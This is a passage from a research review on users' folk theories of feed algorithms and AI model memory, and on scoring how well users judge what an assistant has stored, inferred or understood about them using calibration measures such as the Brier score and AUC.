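Several of these theories could be true at once, since a site can favour both popular posts and close friends. Most of them also gave users little idea of how to change what appeared in their feeds. When the researchers asked people how they would do this, people used only the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories, and eight could think of no way.

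### Where theories come from

In the interviews by DeVito and colleagues, 25 of the 28 participants drew on what they had seen on the platform. Fourteen combined this with information from friends, partners or the media. One exchange student rejected the idea that Instagram favours people nearby, because posts by friends in the United States got no priority over posts by friends in Singapore. The comparison is sensible, but the student may have interacted more with friends at home, which could have hidden an effect of location.

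Another participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said the same. Agreement between users is weak evidence for a theory when they may all be repeating the same rumour.

DeVito and colleagues report that everyone who relied only on the platform had above-average web skills, and everyone who relied only on outside sources had below-average skills. However, by their figures, at most three people relied only on outside sources.

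The researchers judged 17 of the theories to be flexible and 8 to be rigid, and could not classify the rest. People with rigid theories tended to trust their own observations and resisted the extra cards. A confident tone did not always mean a theory was rigid, since one participant presented a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged.

### What YouTube and TikTok users believe

Alvarado and colleagues sorted the YouTube viewers' beliefs into four groups. Viewers thought their recommendations depended on their own previous actions, on what other people watched and liked, on the algorithm's calculations of similarity, and on company policy. Beliefs about policy included the ideas that recommendations were paid for and that psychologists were hired to keep people watching. An audit account can't show what a company pays for or whom it employs, so checking those beliefs would require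 documents or testimony.

The other beliefs largely matched YouTube's public descriptions of its system. However, no viewer mentioned the time they spent watching a video, which YouTube says its system uses.

People can also agree that a factor affects recommendations but disagree about how. One viewer thought that subscribing to a channel brought more videos from that channel, others thought it brought more videos on the same topic, and another thought that channels with many subscribers were recommended more. All of them would answer yes to "Do subscriptions affect recommendations?", but their theories lead to different predictions.

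*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that many acted on their theories about the algorithm. They clicked on posts to get more like them, or quickly skipped posts to signal dislike. The paper also cites research in which TikTok users thought that engagement, posting time and the number of hashtags determined which videos the app recommended.

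*The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), by Lee, Mieczkowski, Ellison and Hancock, describes people who see their own personality and interests reflected in their TikTok feeds. Some users go further and believe that TikTok knows them better than they know themselves. This belief combines the claim that TikTok can predict better than they can which videos they will finish with the claim that it has discovered something about their character or health that they didn't know. The first claim might be true, because people don't keep track of everything they watch, but the second would not follow from it.

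The claim about prediction is easier to test. Before opening the app, a user could list ten subjects they expect to enjoy. Researchers would then show them an unlabelled mix of videos from their own feed, videos on the listed subjects, currently popular videos and videos from a stranger's feed. If the user liked the videos on the listed subjects as much as those from their own feed, the test would provide no evidence that TikTok predicted their tastes better than they did.

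Ordinary use is a poor test of users' theories because people remember the recommendations that fit and forget the ones that don't, as they do with a chatbot's fortune-telling. Some recommendations will also fit by chance, since TikTok tries out new subjects on its users.

### Turning a theory into a test

To test a theory, an evaluator has to turn it into a prediction that could prove false. If a user believes that following and liking shape their TikTok feed, the evaluator can set up two new accounts that behave identically except that one likes cooking videos, and predict that this account will get more cooking videos. If the two feeds differed no more than the feeds of two accounts that behave identically, the result would count against the theory. The evaluator can test following in the same way.

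The theory passes this test, since both actions changed the feed in Boeker and Urman's audit.

Some people may hold a stronger version of this theory, that only following and liking affect what they see. They would then expect to keep cooking videos out of their feed by never liking one. If they were right, an account that watched cooking videos to the end without liking them would get no more of them than an account that skipped them. The audit contradicts this version, because watching posts for longer had about as much effect as liking them. Following and liking do matter, but someone who thinks nothing else does may be puzzled by a feed full of things they never liked.

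Users who test their theories on their own accounts usually have no twin account to compare with, so they may think their likes caused a rise in gardening videos that was actually due to spring.

An evaluator can check some theories against what companies and researchers have published, without running an experiment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that a lot is known about how these systems operate, although people often treat them as black boxes. The evaluator can then use an audit to check whether the system still works as those sources describe.

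### Do phones listen in order to choose advertisements?

Many people believe that their phones listen to their conversations and choose advertisements to match. Bucher (2016) describes a couple in New York who slept on a leaking air mattress and often talked about getting a real one. The boyfriend had also been looking at mattresses on Amazon. If a mattress advertisement had appeared on the woman's phone, she could easily have thought the phone had overheard them, even though his browsing might have explained it.

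If apps listen to conversations to target advertisements, they would transmit audio, or information extracted from it, when nobody has asked them to. Advertisements would also change after a conversation about a product, even if nobody has searched for it or bought it.

Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) tested the first prediction in *Panoptispy*, a study of 17,260 Android apps. They checked the apps' code for the ability to record, and ran apps while inspecting the data they sent. They found no app secretly sending out recordings of conversations, but they found software that recorded the user's screen and sent the recording to another company without telling the user. A search for audio files would miss speech that an app had already converted to text, and automated tests may not trigger everything an app does in ordinary use.

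The security firm Wandera tested the second prediction in 2019. It put two phones in a room where pet food advertisements played for half an hour a day, and two identical phones in a silent room. After three days, the phones in the room with the advertisements had not shown any for pet food, and their data use had not risen noticeably. The comparison with phones in a silent room made this a much better test than most people's experience, but four phones over three days could miss a rare effect. A larger version should include phones on which someone searches for pet food. If those phones showed no pet food advertisements either, the test could not detect targeting of any kind.

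In *Is My Phone Listening In?* (2019), Kröger and Raschke reviewed the arguments on both sides. They found no good evidence of large-scale eavesdropping but argued that existing tests had not ruled it out, since a phone could process speech on the device and send very little data. Tests have not supported the belief that phones eavesdrop, and other explanations can account for the experience.

One explanation is coincidence. Suppose someone sees 100 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something they talked about that day:

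chance of a match in one day = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

chance of at least one match in 30 days = 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

The numbers are invented, but they show that almost everyone could have such an experience within a month even if phones never listened. People notice the advertisement that matches their conversation and ignore the thousands that don't. They may also have seen it before the conversation without paying attention, in which case it could have prompted the conversation.

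Ordinary tracking makes a match between a conversation and an ad much more likely than coincidence alone would. Advertisers can use searches, purchases, location and the browsing of other people in the same household, and these data often have the same cause as the conversation. A couple who have just moved will talk about mattresses, look at them and have a new address, so an advertiser who knows only about the move has good reason to show them a mattress ad.

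Users can't tell from the striking cases they remember whether phones listen to conversations to target advertisements. To test this, they could write down 20 unusual products, choose ten at random to talk about near the phone, and never search for any of the 20. If phones listen, advertisements for the ten products they talked about should appear more often than advertisements for the other ten. Someone who doesn't know which products they talked about should count the advertisements.

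### When people can predict an algorithm

Researchers can check a theory more directly when they have built the algorithm themselves. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people in the United States to work out how a feed of political posts was ranked. They argue that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions:

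- It is *available* if the idea behind it comes readily to mind when people see its output.
- It is *compact* if people can think of its behaviour as a single idea.
- It is *aligned* if it applies that idea in the same way as the person would.

These conditions concern how people think about the algorithm, so the code can be simple or complicated. The table shows five of the 25 algorithms.

| Posts ranked by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
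|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity, scored by a deep learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant saw a feed from one algorithm, starting with six posts that it ranked very high and six that it ranked very low. They then looked at pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. After ten practice questions with feedback, they answered 30 more without it.

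People answered 85% of the 30 questions correctly when the algorithm met all three conditions. When it failed at least one, they answered 54% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People's accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all three conditions and at most 61.6% for the others.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Someone who has identified the right idea will almost always predict the algorithm correctly if it applies that idea as they would. The more informative finding is that many people identified the idea within minutes from a few posts, even when a large neural network did the ranking, but almost nobody identified a simple count of pronouns.

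Real feeds are probably harder to predict. Each test pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, so the differences were large. None of the algorithms was personalized. Popowski and colleagues suggest that personalized feeds might be easy to understand as "it picks what I like", but this doesn't help predict which of two videos someone will get when they would like both.

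### Wrong theories and misplaced confidence

Only 133 participants described a theory that matched the algorithm closely or completely, and 125 of them had been given an algorithm that met all three conditions. The other participants mostly relied on familiar ideas. When an algorithm did not use likes, views or other signs of engagement, 44% of people still thought it did.

Some wrong theories still predicted well. One participant put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In these posts, word count happened to correlate with that ratio. Ranking the test pairs by replies also gave the same answers as ranking them by likes. To find out which theory is right, an evaluator has to use pairs of posts that the theories rank differently, such as a post with many likes and few replies and one with few likes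 and many replies.

More than 50 people added features to their theory when practice questions contradicted a simpler one. Many ended up with a list of features, such as views, retweets, date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't say how they combined. Such a list is hard to disprove because at least one feature will usually fit the result. Popowski and colleagues think this makes people overconfident, and report that some participants were too confident in wrong partial theories.

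The quoted comments give only weak support for this, since people with wrong theories often hedged, saying things like "I'm still not sure". Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale during the test. Comparing those ratings with the accuracy of people who held partial theories would give better evidence.

### Four ideas about an assistant's memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought an assistant remembers them, focusing on ChatGPT's memory feature. The participants' answers fell into four groups.

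| Idea of memory | What people thought | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary buffer | The assistant remembers only within one conversation | True when memory is off, but saved notes carry over when it is on |
| Extra training | Conversations become part of the model's general knowledge | Memory does not change the model, although a company may separately train on conversations |
| Active processing | The assistant summarizes or selects what to remember | The closest match, especially when people described a separate store of notes |
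| Acknowledged uncertainty | They did not know how it works | Contains no definite claim to check |

These differences affect what people do. Some who believed in a temporary buffer opened a new chat to reset an assistant that kept following a bad instruction. This clears the old conversation, but a saved note containing the same instruction would still apply in the new one. People who thought of memory as training worried that their private information could reach other users. Memory alone does not cause this, but their worry could be justified if the company trained its models on their conversations.

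Some participants who seem to be wrong may have accurately described a different product. Participants also used Kimi, a Chinese assistant, and older versions of ChatGPT, and some had never used a memory feature. An evaluator should check each person's belief against the assistant and settings that person uses.

Users can test most of these ideas with a fact that the assistant could not guess, such as the name of their parrot, Quibble. They mention the name in one conversation and ask for it in another. If the assistant gives the name, the temporary buffer theory is wrong for that assistant. If it can no longer give the name after the user deletes the saved note and the old conversation, the name was probably stored in one or both of those and not in the model.

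The training theory is harder to test. It implies that the name could survive deletion or appear in a stranger's conversation, but a company may take months to train and release a new model. Finding nothing the next day would therefore not count against the theory.

### When an inaccurate theory is good enough

Some researchers judge folk theories by whether they help people rather than by whether they are true. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton. Some people thought a thermostat worked like a tap, so that a higher setting made more heat flow. It actually switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature, but people with the tap theory sometimes managed their heating better and used less energy.

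DeVito and colleagues similarly call a theory "good enough" if it helps someone reach their goals. One student from India came to believe that hashtags were the main factor in who saw an Instagram post. After the student started using more of them, the posts got more attention, including from the friends at home they were meant for. The theory may have exaggerated the importance of hashtags and still led to a good decision. However, the posts might have gained attention anyway, so claims that a theory is useful need a comparison, as do claims that it is true.

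A theory can also stop being useful when the platform changes. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 organizers of Chinese pop fan groups for two years. The organizers developed theories of ranking algorithms and got large numbers of fans to act on them. Fans of Korean pop used a similar tactic on the music service Melon, playing songs on mute to raise their idols in the charts. In 2023, Melon stopped counting muted plays. The change suggests that the fans' theory had been right, but playing songs on mute no longer helped their idols.

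How accurate a user's theory needs to be depends on what they use it for. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a theory that a feed favours popular posts and demotes inappropriate ones. This is accurate enough for someone looking for entertainment. But someone who wants to write about past self-harm and find others in recovery needs to know exactly what the platform treats as inappropriate, because a wrong guess could keep the post from reaching those people.

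## Scoring how well users judge what a system understands about them

People often say that an assistant or a feed understands them, but that statement is too ambiguous to score. A user might mean that her assistant has saved that she is vegetarian, that it has inferred that she is unhappy at work, that it could predict which of two holidays she would book, or that it correctly interpreted "make this shorter". Any of these could be true without the others, so the evaluator can ask her how likely she thinks each one is to be true, then check whether it is.

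### Four claims to check

| What the user believes | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It has stored this fact about me | Look in its memory records | The records may be incomplete, and a stored fact may never affect an answer |
| It infers this about me, though I never said it | Ask the system what it infers, and ask the user whether it is true | Asking may prompt a new inference, and people can be wrong about themselves |
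| It can predict what I will choose | Compare a hidden prediction with the choice | Some choices are easy to predict for anyone |
| It grasped this request | Compare its interpretation with what the user wrote down beforehand | The user may not have had a precise intention |

Memory records have become harder to use as an answer key. In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations in the background. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read a "memory summary". But a reply in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, cites the company's help page as saying that the summary may not include every memory. OpenAI also says that turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if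 the user turns memory back on. An evaluator who treats everything missing from the summary as unknown to ChatGPT will count some correct user beliefs as mistakes.

Even a complete record doesn't show what the assistant uses. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) separates failures to store information from failures to retrieve it or act on it. Someone who says "it knows I'm vegetarian" could mean that a note exists or that the next recipe will contain no meat, so the question has to specify which. To test whether the assistant uses a fact, the evaluator can look at ChatGPT's "memory sources", which Engadget describes as showing the information behind a personalized answer, or remove the fact and repeat the request.

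Inferences need two checks: whether the system drew the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is true. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A language model could infer something about her job, health and relationship with her manager, although she mentioned none of these. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their own conversations, and the users rated 77% as accurate.

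The researchers' program generated the inferences, so that figure doesn't describe ChatGPT's own. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of a typical inference, because participants picked about half of the 215 because they stood out, and the program picked the most sensitive of the rest. People tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, but they can catch specific errors. For example, one participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the program mistook a detail from it for a fact about the participant.

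To test a prediction, the evaluator has to record it and hide it from the user until they have chosen, since seeing a recommendation can change the choice. Predictions also have to beat a popularity baseline, which would be right 80% of the time if 80% of people preferred the same holiday.

For requests, users similarly need to write down what they want before they see the answer. Otherwise, a plausible answer may persuade them that it was what they meant.

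### Calibration and the Brier score

A user's beliefs are well calibrated if they come true as often as the user expects. Of all the facts that someone says are 80% likely to be in memory, about 80% should be there. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities is from what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

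Squaring the gap gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose someone thinks a fact is 70% likely to be in memory. If they say 70%, they can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, they can expect a worse score of 0.30. Without squaring, exaggerating would give a better score, because the expected gap would be 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

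In an invented example, a user estimates how likely it is that an assistant has stored each of five facts:

| Fact | Stated probability | In memory? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Has a bad knee | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| Is learning Portuguese | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Lives in Leeds | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Has a sister who is getting married | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.14, so the Brier score is 1.14 ÷ 5 = 0.228. Someone who gave every fact a probability of 0.4 would have scored 0.24, almost as good. The user's average confidence was 68%, but the assistant had stored only 40% of the facts, so the user overestimated its memory by 28 percentage points.

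### Overestimating and failing to discriminate

The user ranked the facts well, even though the near tie with a constant guess makes it look as if they knew almost nothing about what the assistant had stored. Of the six pairs of one stored and one unstored fact, the user gave the stored fact a higher probability in five and tied in one. Counting the tie as half gives 5.5 ÷ 6 = 0.92. This measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is 1 for someone who always ranks true claims above false ones and 0.5 for someone who can't tell them apart.

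The table compares this user with three others who judged the same five facts.

| Answers | Overestimate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 28 points | 0.92 | 0.228 |
| The user's own, each lowered by 28 points | 0 | 0.92 | 0.150 |
| 0.68 for every fact | 28 points | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| 0.40 for every fact | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |

A user who gives every fact a 0.40 chance of being known to the assistant is perfectly calibrated if the assistant has 40% of them, but can't tell which ones it has. Another user has a good idea of which facts the assistant has, but is too confident about nearly all of them. A Brier score combines both kinds of error, so an evaluator should report the overestimate and the AUC alongside it. The errors also call for different help. Someone who overestimates needs to be less confident in general, while someone who can't tell which facts the assistant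 has needs to learn what it keeps.

Five facts are too few to support these conclusions about a real person. If the assistant had also stored the bad knee, the user's Brier score would have been 0.108 instead of 0.228, and the overestimate would have been 8 points instead of 28. The standard error of the 28-point figure is about 19 points. With 100 similar judgements, it would be about 4. Five answers are also too few to check whether things the user calls 80% likely are true 80% of the time, because the user gave that probability only twice.

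A brief literature search found no study that asks users how likely an assistant is to have stored particular facts about them and scores their answers against its records. The closest evidence comes from studies of conversation between people, of beliefs about what language models know or can infer, and of a companion program.

### Overestimating how well other people understand

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers then judged whether the listener had understood. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that the study used 40 speaker-listener pairs and 16 sentences, and that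 the speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous.

Schonwlad writes that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time, and that they made the opposite mistake in only 12% of cases. But listeners misunderstood only 39% of the sentences overall, so the three figures can't all be right as described. They are consistent if speakers thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener misunderstood, and thought they had been misunderstood in 12% of the cases where the listener understood. Speakers would then have expected to succeed about 72% of the time but actually succeeded 61%, an overestimate of 11 points. They would also have had some ability to tell when they had been understood, since they expected success much more often when the listener did understand.

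In a second experiment, other people who knew the intended meaning heard recordings and judged whether the listeners had understood. They did not systematically overestimate how often the listeners understood, so knowing the intended meaning is not enough to produce the error. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how ambiguous their words are. If the same applies to writing a request for an assistant, a colleague who knows what the writer wants may judge better than the writer whether the request is clear.

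The listeners were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood, so asking the recipient "Did you understand?" is a poor check, at least when the recipient is a person. In a later experiment quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, Chinese speakers thought listeners had understood them 70% of the time, which was 26 points too high. The listeners overestimated their own understanding by 41 points.

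*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a Chinese dialect because Spanish, being closer to Italian, made them more confident. An assistant's fluent replies might similarly make users too confident that it has understood them, but these experiments involved only people.

### Judging what a language model knows

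In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected the kind of probabilities that a Brier score requires. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

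| Model and type of question | AUC of people's estimates | AUC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the two apart. The models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

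On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Someone who correctly believed the model was usually more accurate than that would have looked overconfident.

The same problem could affect a study of memory. If the researchers list mostly facts that the assistant has not stored, almost everyone will appear to overestimate how much it remembers. AUC is much less sensitive to the proportion of stored facts in the list, because it compares stored facts with unstored ones.

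Users also have to guess what a system can do from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, focusing increasingly on pairs that did change people's estimates, and trained a program to predict when people would make a change. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

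Vafa and colleagues then used the program to estimate what people would expect of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when wrongly trusting a model and wrongly distrusting it counted equally, but it came last when the researchers assumed that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

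The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the strictest setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best score, 0.392. The score at this setting is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so people would doubt GPT-4's wrong answers only about one percentage point less than Alpaca's. The doubts were also the program's predictions, not what people said about these models.

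In a study by Vafa and colleagues, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position one footballer would be playing after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical question. People who saw the correct answer had become more confident that it would get the other question right. The study did not test personal facts, but someone whose assistant remembers their daughter's name may similarly assume that it remembers her nut allergy, when it may have saved only the name.

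### Guessing what a model can infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) came closest to scoring beliefs about what a system can learn about someone. They showed each of 240 Americans four short comments and asked how likely a language model was to infer each of eight things about the writer, such as age, occupation and place of birth. The model could infer only one of the eight from each comment. For example, it could infer that one writer was a taxi driver from a comment about getting more respect from people for "driving them around."

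Participants recognized the correct attribute 48% of the time. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four attributes right, and 14% missed all four.

Wang and colleagues compare the 48% with a chance level of 40%, because two of the five possible answers, "likely" and "very likely", counted as correct. But a person who tossed a coin between "likely" and "unlikely" would score 50%, and a person who always answered "likely" would score 100%. A second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes, averaged 0.58. Either strategy would get 0.50 on this score, so it is better evidence that people had some ability to discriminate, though not much.

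The study can't show how well people judge what an assistant knows about them, because the comments were synthetic and about invented people. The answers also can't be used to calculate a Brier score, because options such as "likely" aren't numerical probabilities. Replacing the five options with a scale from 0 to 100% would solve the second problem.

### A companion that seemed to be learning

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared a system's estimates of people's emotions with their own reports. For 14 days, 19 adults described events in their lives to a companion program, which estimated how they felt, talked with them and offered guidance. Before and after each conversation, participants rated their feelings on nine-point scales without seeing the program's estimates. The program also kept a short memory of earlier conversations, including corrections.

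At the end, participants rated how much the companion had learned about them over time at 5.37 out of 7. But its error in estimating how pleasant or unpleasant they felt averaged 1.20 points and did not fall significantly (p = 0.087).

The participants may still have been right. The estimated trend in error was downward, by a rough calculation from about 1.3 points to 1.1 over the two weeks, and a study of only 19 people could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. The companion might also have learned things about people's lives that didn't help it estimate their mood. In interviews, one participant described it recognizing a new habit of going to a café after work. But twelve people said it had forgotten things, and nine said that their corrections hadn't lasted or that they had stopped correcting it.

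The ratings from individual sessions are more informative. If people felt better understood when the companion read their emotions more accurately, higher ratings of understanding should go with smaller errors. But the correlation between these ratings and the errors in estimating how pleasant people felt was close to zero (plausible range −0.17 to 0.15). Participants felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. This is reasonable evidence that it understood what they had said, but weak evidence that it estimated their mood accurately.

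People also felt somewhat better after conversations in which they felt understood (r = 0.13). Feeling understood may have improved their mood, or people whose mood had improved may have judged the companion more kindly.

### What ChatGPT had stored

Dash and colleagues inventoried 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users but did not ask the users what they thought ChatGPT had stored. A study that did ask could check the users' answers against this kind of inventory. The inventory suggests that people could either overestimate or underestimate what ChatGPT has stored about them.

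People who think ChatGPT saves only what they ask it to save will underestimate how much it remembers, since nearly all the memories were saved without an explicit request. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* could encourage this mistake because it describes saved memories as details users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Other OpenAI documentation that Dash and colleagues examined does state that ChatGPT may save details without being asked. In interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that some people think an assistant remembers only within one conversation, and these people would also underestimate how much it remembers.

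ChatGPT doesn't save a memory from most messages, so users who think it saves everything will overestimate what it has stored about them. Fifteen of the 80 users had no recorded memories. Even in conversations that produced at least one memory, only 9% of users' messages led to one. Many messages contain no personal facts, so this 9% is not the chance that ChatGPT saves a given fact.

Users may also not expect the kind of information the notes contain. About 52% of the memories described the user's state of mind, most often something the user wanted. A test that covered only names, jobs and diets would miss about half of what ChatGPT keeps.

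Most of the memories reflected what users had said. A language model classified 77% of them as stating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as following logically from them, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, a user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got a memory saying that they liked Nirvana. Some of the 4% may have come from uploaded files that the model wasn't given. Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users said. That figure appears to be the average share of a memory's words that also occurred in the user's messages or earlier memories, which is a weaker test because common words will match anyway.

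Inaccurate memories make users' beliefs about what a system has stored harder to score. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes turned temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Suppose a user mentions a week of headaches and the assistant saves "suffers from migraines". If the user says there is an 80% chance that the assistant stored the headaches, the evaluator needs a rule for whether the migraine note counts. The simplest approach is to ask users whether the system stored an exact statement. The correct answer is then no for "had headaches for a week" and yes for "suffers from migraines", even though the user doesn't suffer from migraines.

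### A study that would score these beliefs

Researchers could avoid the problem of incomplete records by running the assistant themselves, with a full log of what it stores and what it adds to each request. Suppose 200 people use it for two weeks for ordinary tasks. Before they start, they complete a questionnaire about their habits, preferences and circumstances, which the assistant never sees. The study would then test each claim separately:

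- **Storage.** The researchers draw 20 facts at random from those each person mentioned in conversation. The person estimates the chance that the assistant has stored each one, and the log provides the answer. Random selection matters because a hand-picked list could make people look overconfident or underconfident.
- **Inference.** People estimate the chance that the assistant would attribute each of ten unstated traits or preferences to them. The researchers ask the assistant several times and see what it usually says. The questionnaire shows separately whether it was right.
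- **Prediction.** The assistant secretly predicts which of two recipes or films the person will choose, ten times. Before each choice, the person estimates the chance that it will be right. The researchers also record how often simply predicting the more popular option would have worked.
- **Understanding a request.** Ten times, people write down what they want before sending a request and estimate the chance that the assistant will interpret it correctly. A second person who knows the intention reads the request and makes the same estimate, as in Keysar and Henly's second experiment.

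The researchers would report the overestimate, AUC and Brier score for each claim. They could pay people more for lower Brier scores, since people can expect their best score when they report what they actually believe. They should also compare each person's score on storage with that of a simple rule based on other users, such as "it stores 60% of dietary facts and 20% of facts about relatives". A user who can't beat this rule may know what assistants generally save but not what this one has saved about them.

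The study also needs a control for flattery. Interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said a chatbot understood them when it remembered relevant details or recognized feelings they hadn't stated. They also valued replies that validated their feelings. An assistant can validate someone's feelings without knowing anything about them, so warm answers may raise users' estimates of how much it knows.

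To test this, the researchers could randomly assign half the participants to a flattering version. A second language model would rewrite every answer in both groups, adding praise and validation in one and keeping a neutral tone in the other. The rewritten answers should have the same length, advice and personal details, and independent readers should confirm that they differ only in tone. The results for storage might look like this invented example:

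| | Neutral | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Share of facts stored | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Overestimate | 15 points | 22 points |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Flattery raised people's confidence by 11 points, of which 7 were false confidence. The other 4 were justified, perhaps because people told the friendlier assistant more about things it tends to save. The AUC did not change, so people were no worse at telling which facts the assistant had stored. With 100 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference if people's general tendency to overestimate has a standard deviation of 15 points.

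At the end of the study, the researchers would ask participants to rate the statement "This assistant understands me" from 1 to 7. They could check whether people who gave higher ratings had an assistant that stored more about them, made more accurate inferences about them, predicted their choices better or misread fewer of their requests. If the ratings rose with flattery and were unrelated to all four measures, companies could not use them as evidence that an assistant understands its users.

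## Changing the system so that users' beliefs become more accurate

Telling users more about a system can make them like it better without correcting their beliefs about it. An evaluator therefore has to measure those beliefs before and after a change and compare them with what the system does. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that her assistant has stored her nut allergy, when it has not. A new memory page works if it lowers her estimate to, say, 20%, and fails if she still says 90%, regardless of whether she trusts the assistant more or less than before.

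Average trust would be a poor measure even if trust always changed with belief. A page that corrected everyone's beliefs should lower the trust of people who overestimate the assistant and raise the trust of those who underestimate it, so the average might not change.

The test needs a control group, because people also learn about a system by using it. The second round needs new questions, because people may remember the answers to the old ones. The system also has to stay the same between rounds. If the assistant starts storing allergies, a user who wrongly believed it already did so becomes right without learning anything.

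### Warnings

The easiest change is to add a sentence telling users not to expect too much. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested a much stronger warning than any company would use. They analysed data from 64 people who identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Participants did the task once supposedly with an AI that adjusted the pace to their stress, and once without it. There was no AI in either round. The researchers told one group that the system had improved people's performance, and the other that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable.

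Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Across their estimates from before and after the task, participants put their scores at 142 of 200 letters with the AI and 130 without it. Their actual scores differed by about 1.4 letters. Participants also reacted 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on. Kloft and colleagues call this a placebo effect, but the speed difference was about the same in people who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI.

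The warning may have had some effect. The group that heard about harm rated overall performance about half a point lower, on average, than the other group on a seven-point scale. The difference could be due to chance, but the plausible range includes a reduction of a full point.

A follow-up suggests that many people don't absorb a warning. All 90 participants read the negative description online, and 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

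| Expected effect of the AI | No need to pass the questions | Had to pass | Answer meaning "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1–7) | 5.11 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Speed (0–100) | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Extra letters correct, out of 200 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Since there was no AI, "no effect" was the accurate answer. The questions therefore made beliefs more accurate, roughly halving the error on the first two measures and nearly removing it on the third. In *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, Welsch concludes that telling people an AI doesn't work isn't enough to make them pessimistic about it. That seems right for a warning people can skim, but one they have to understand works better.

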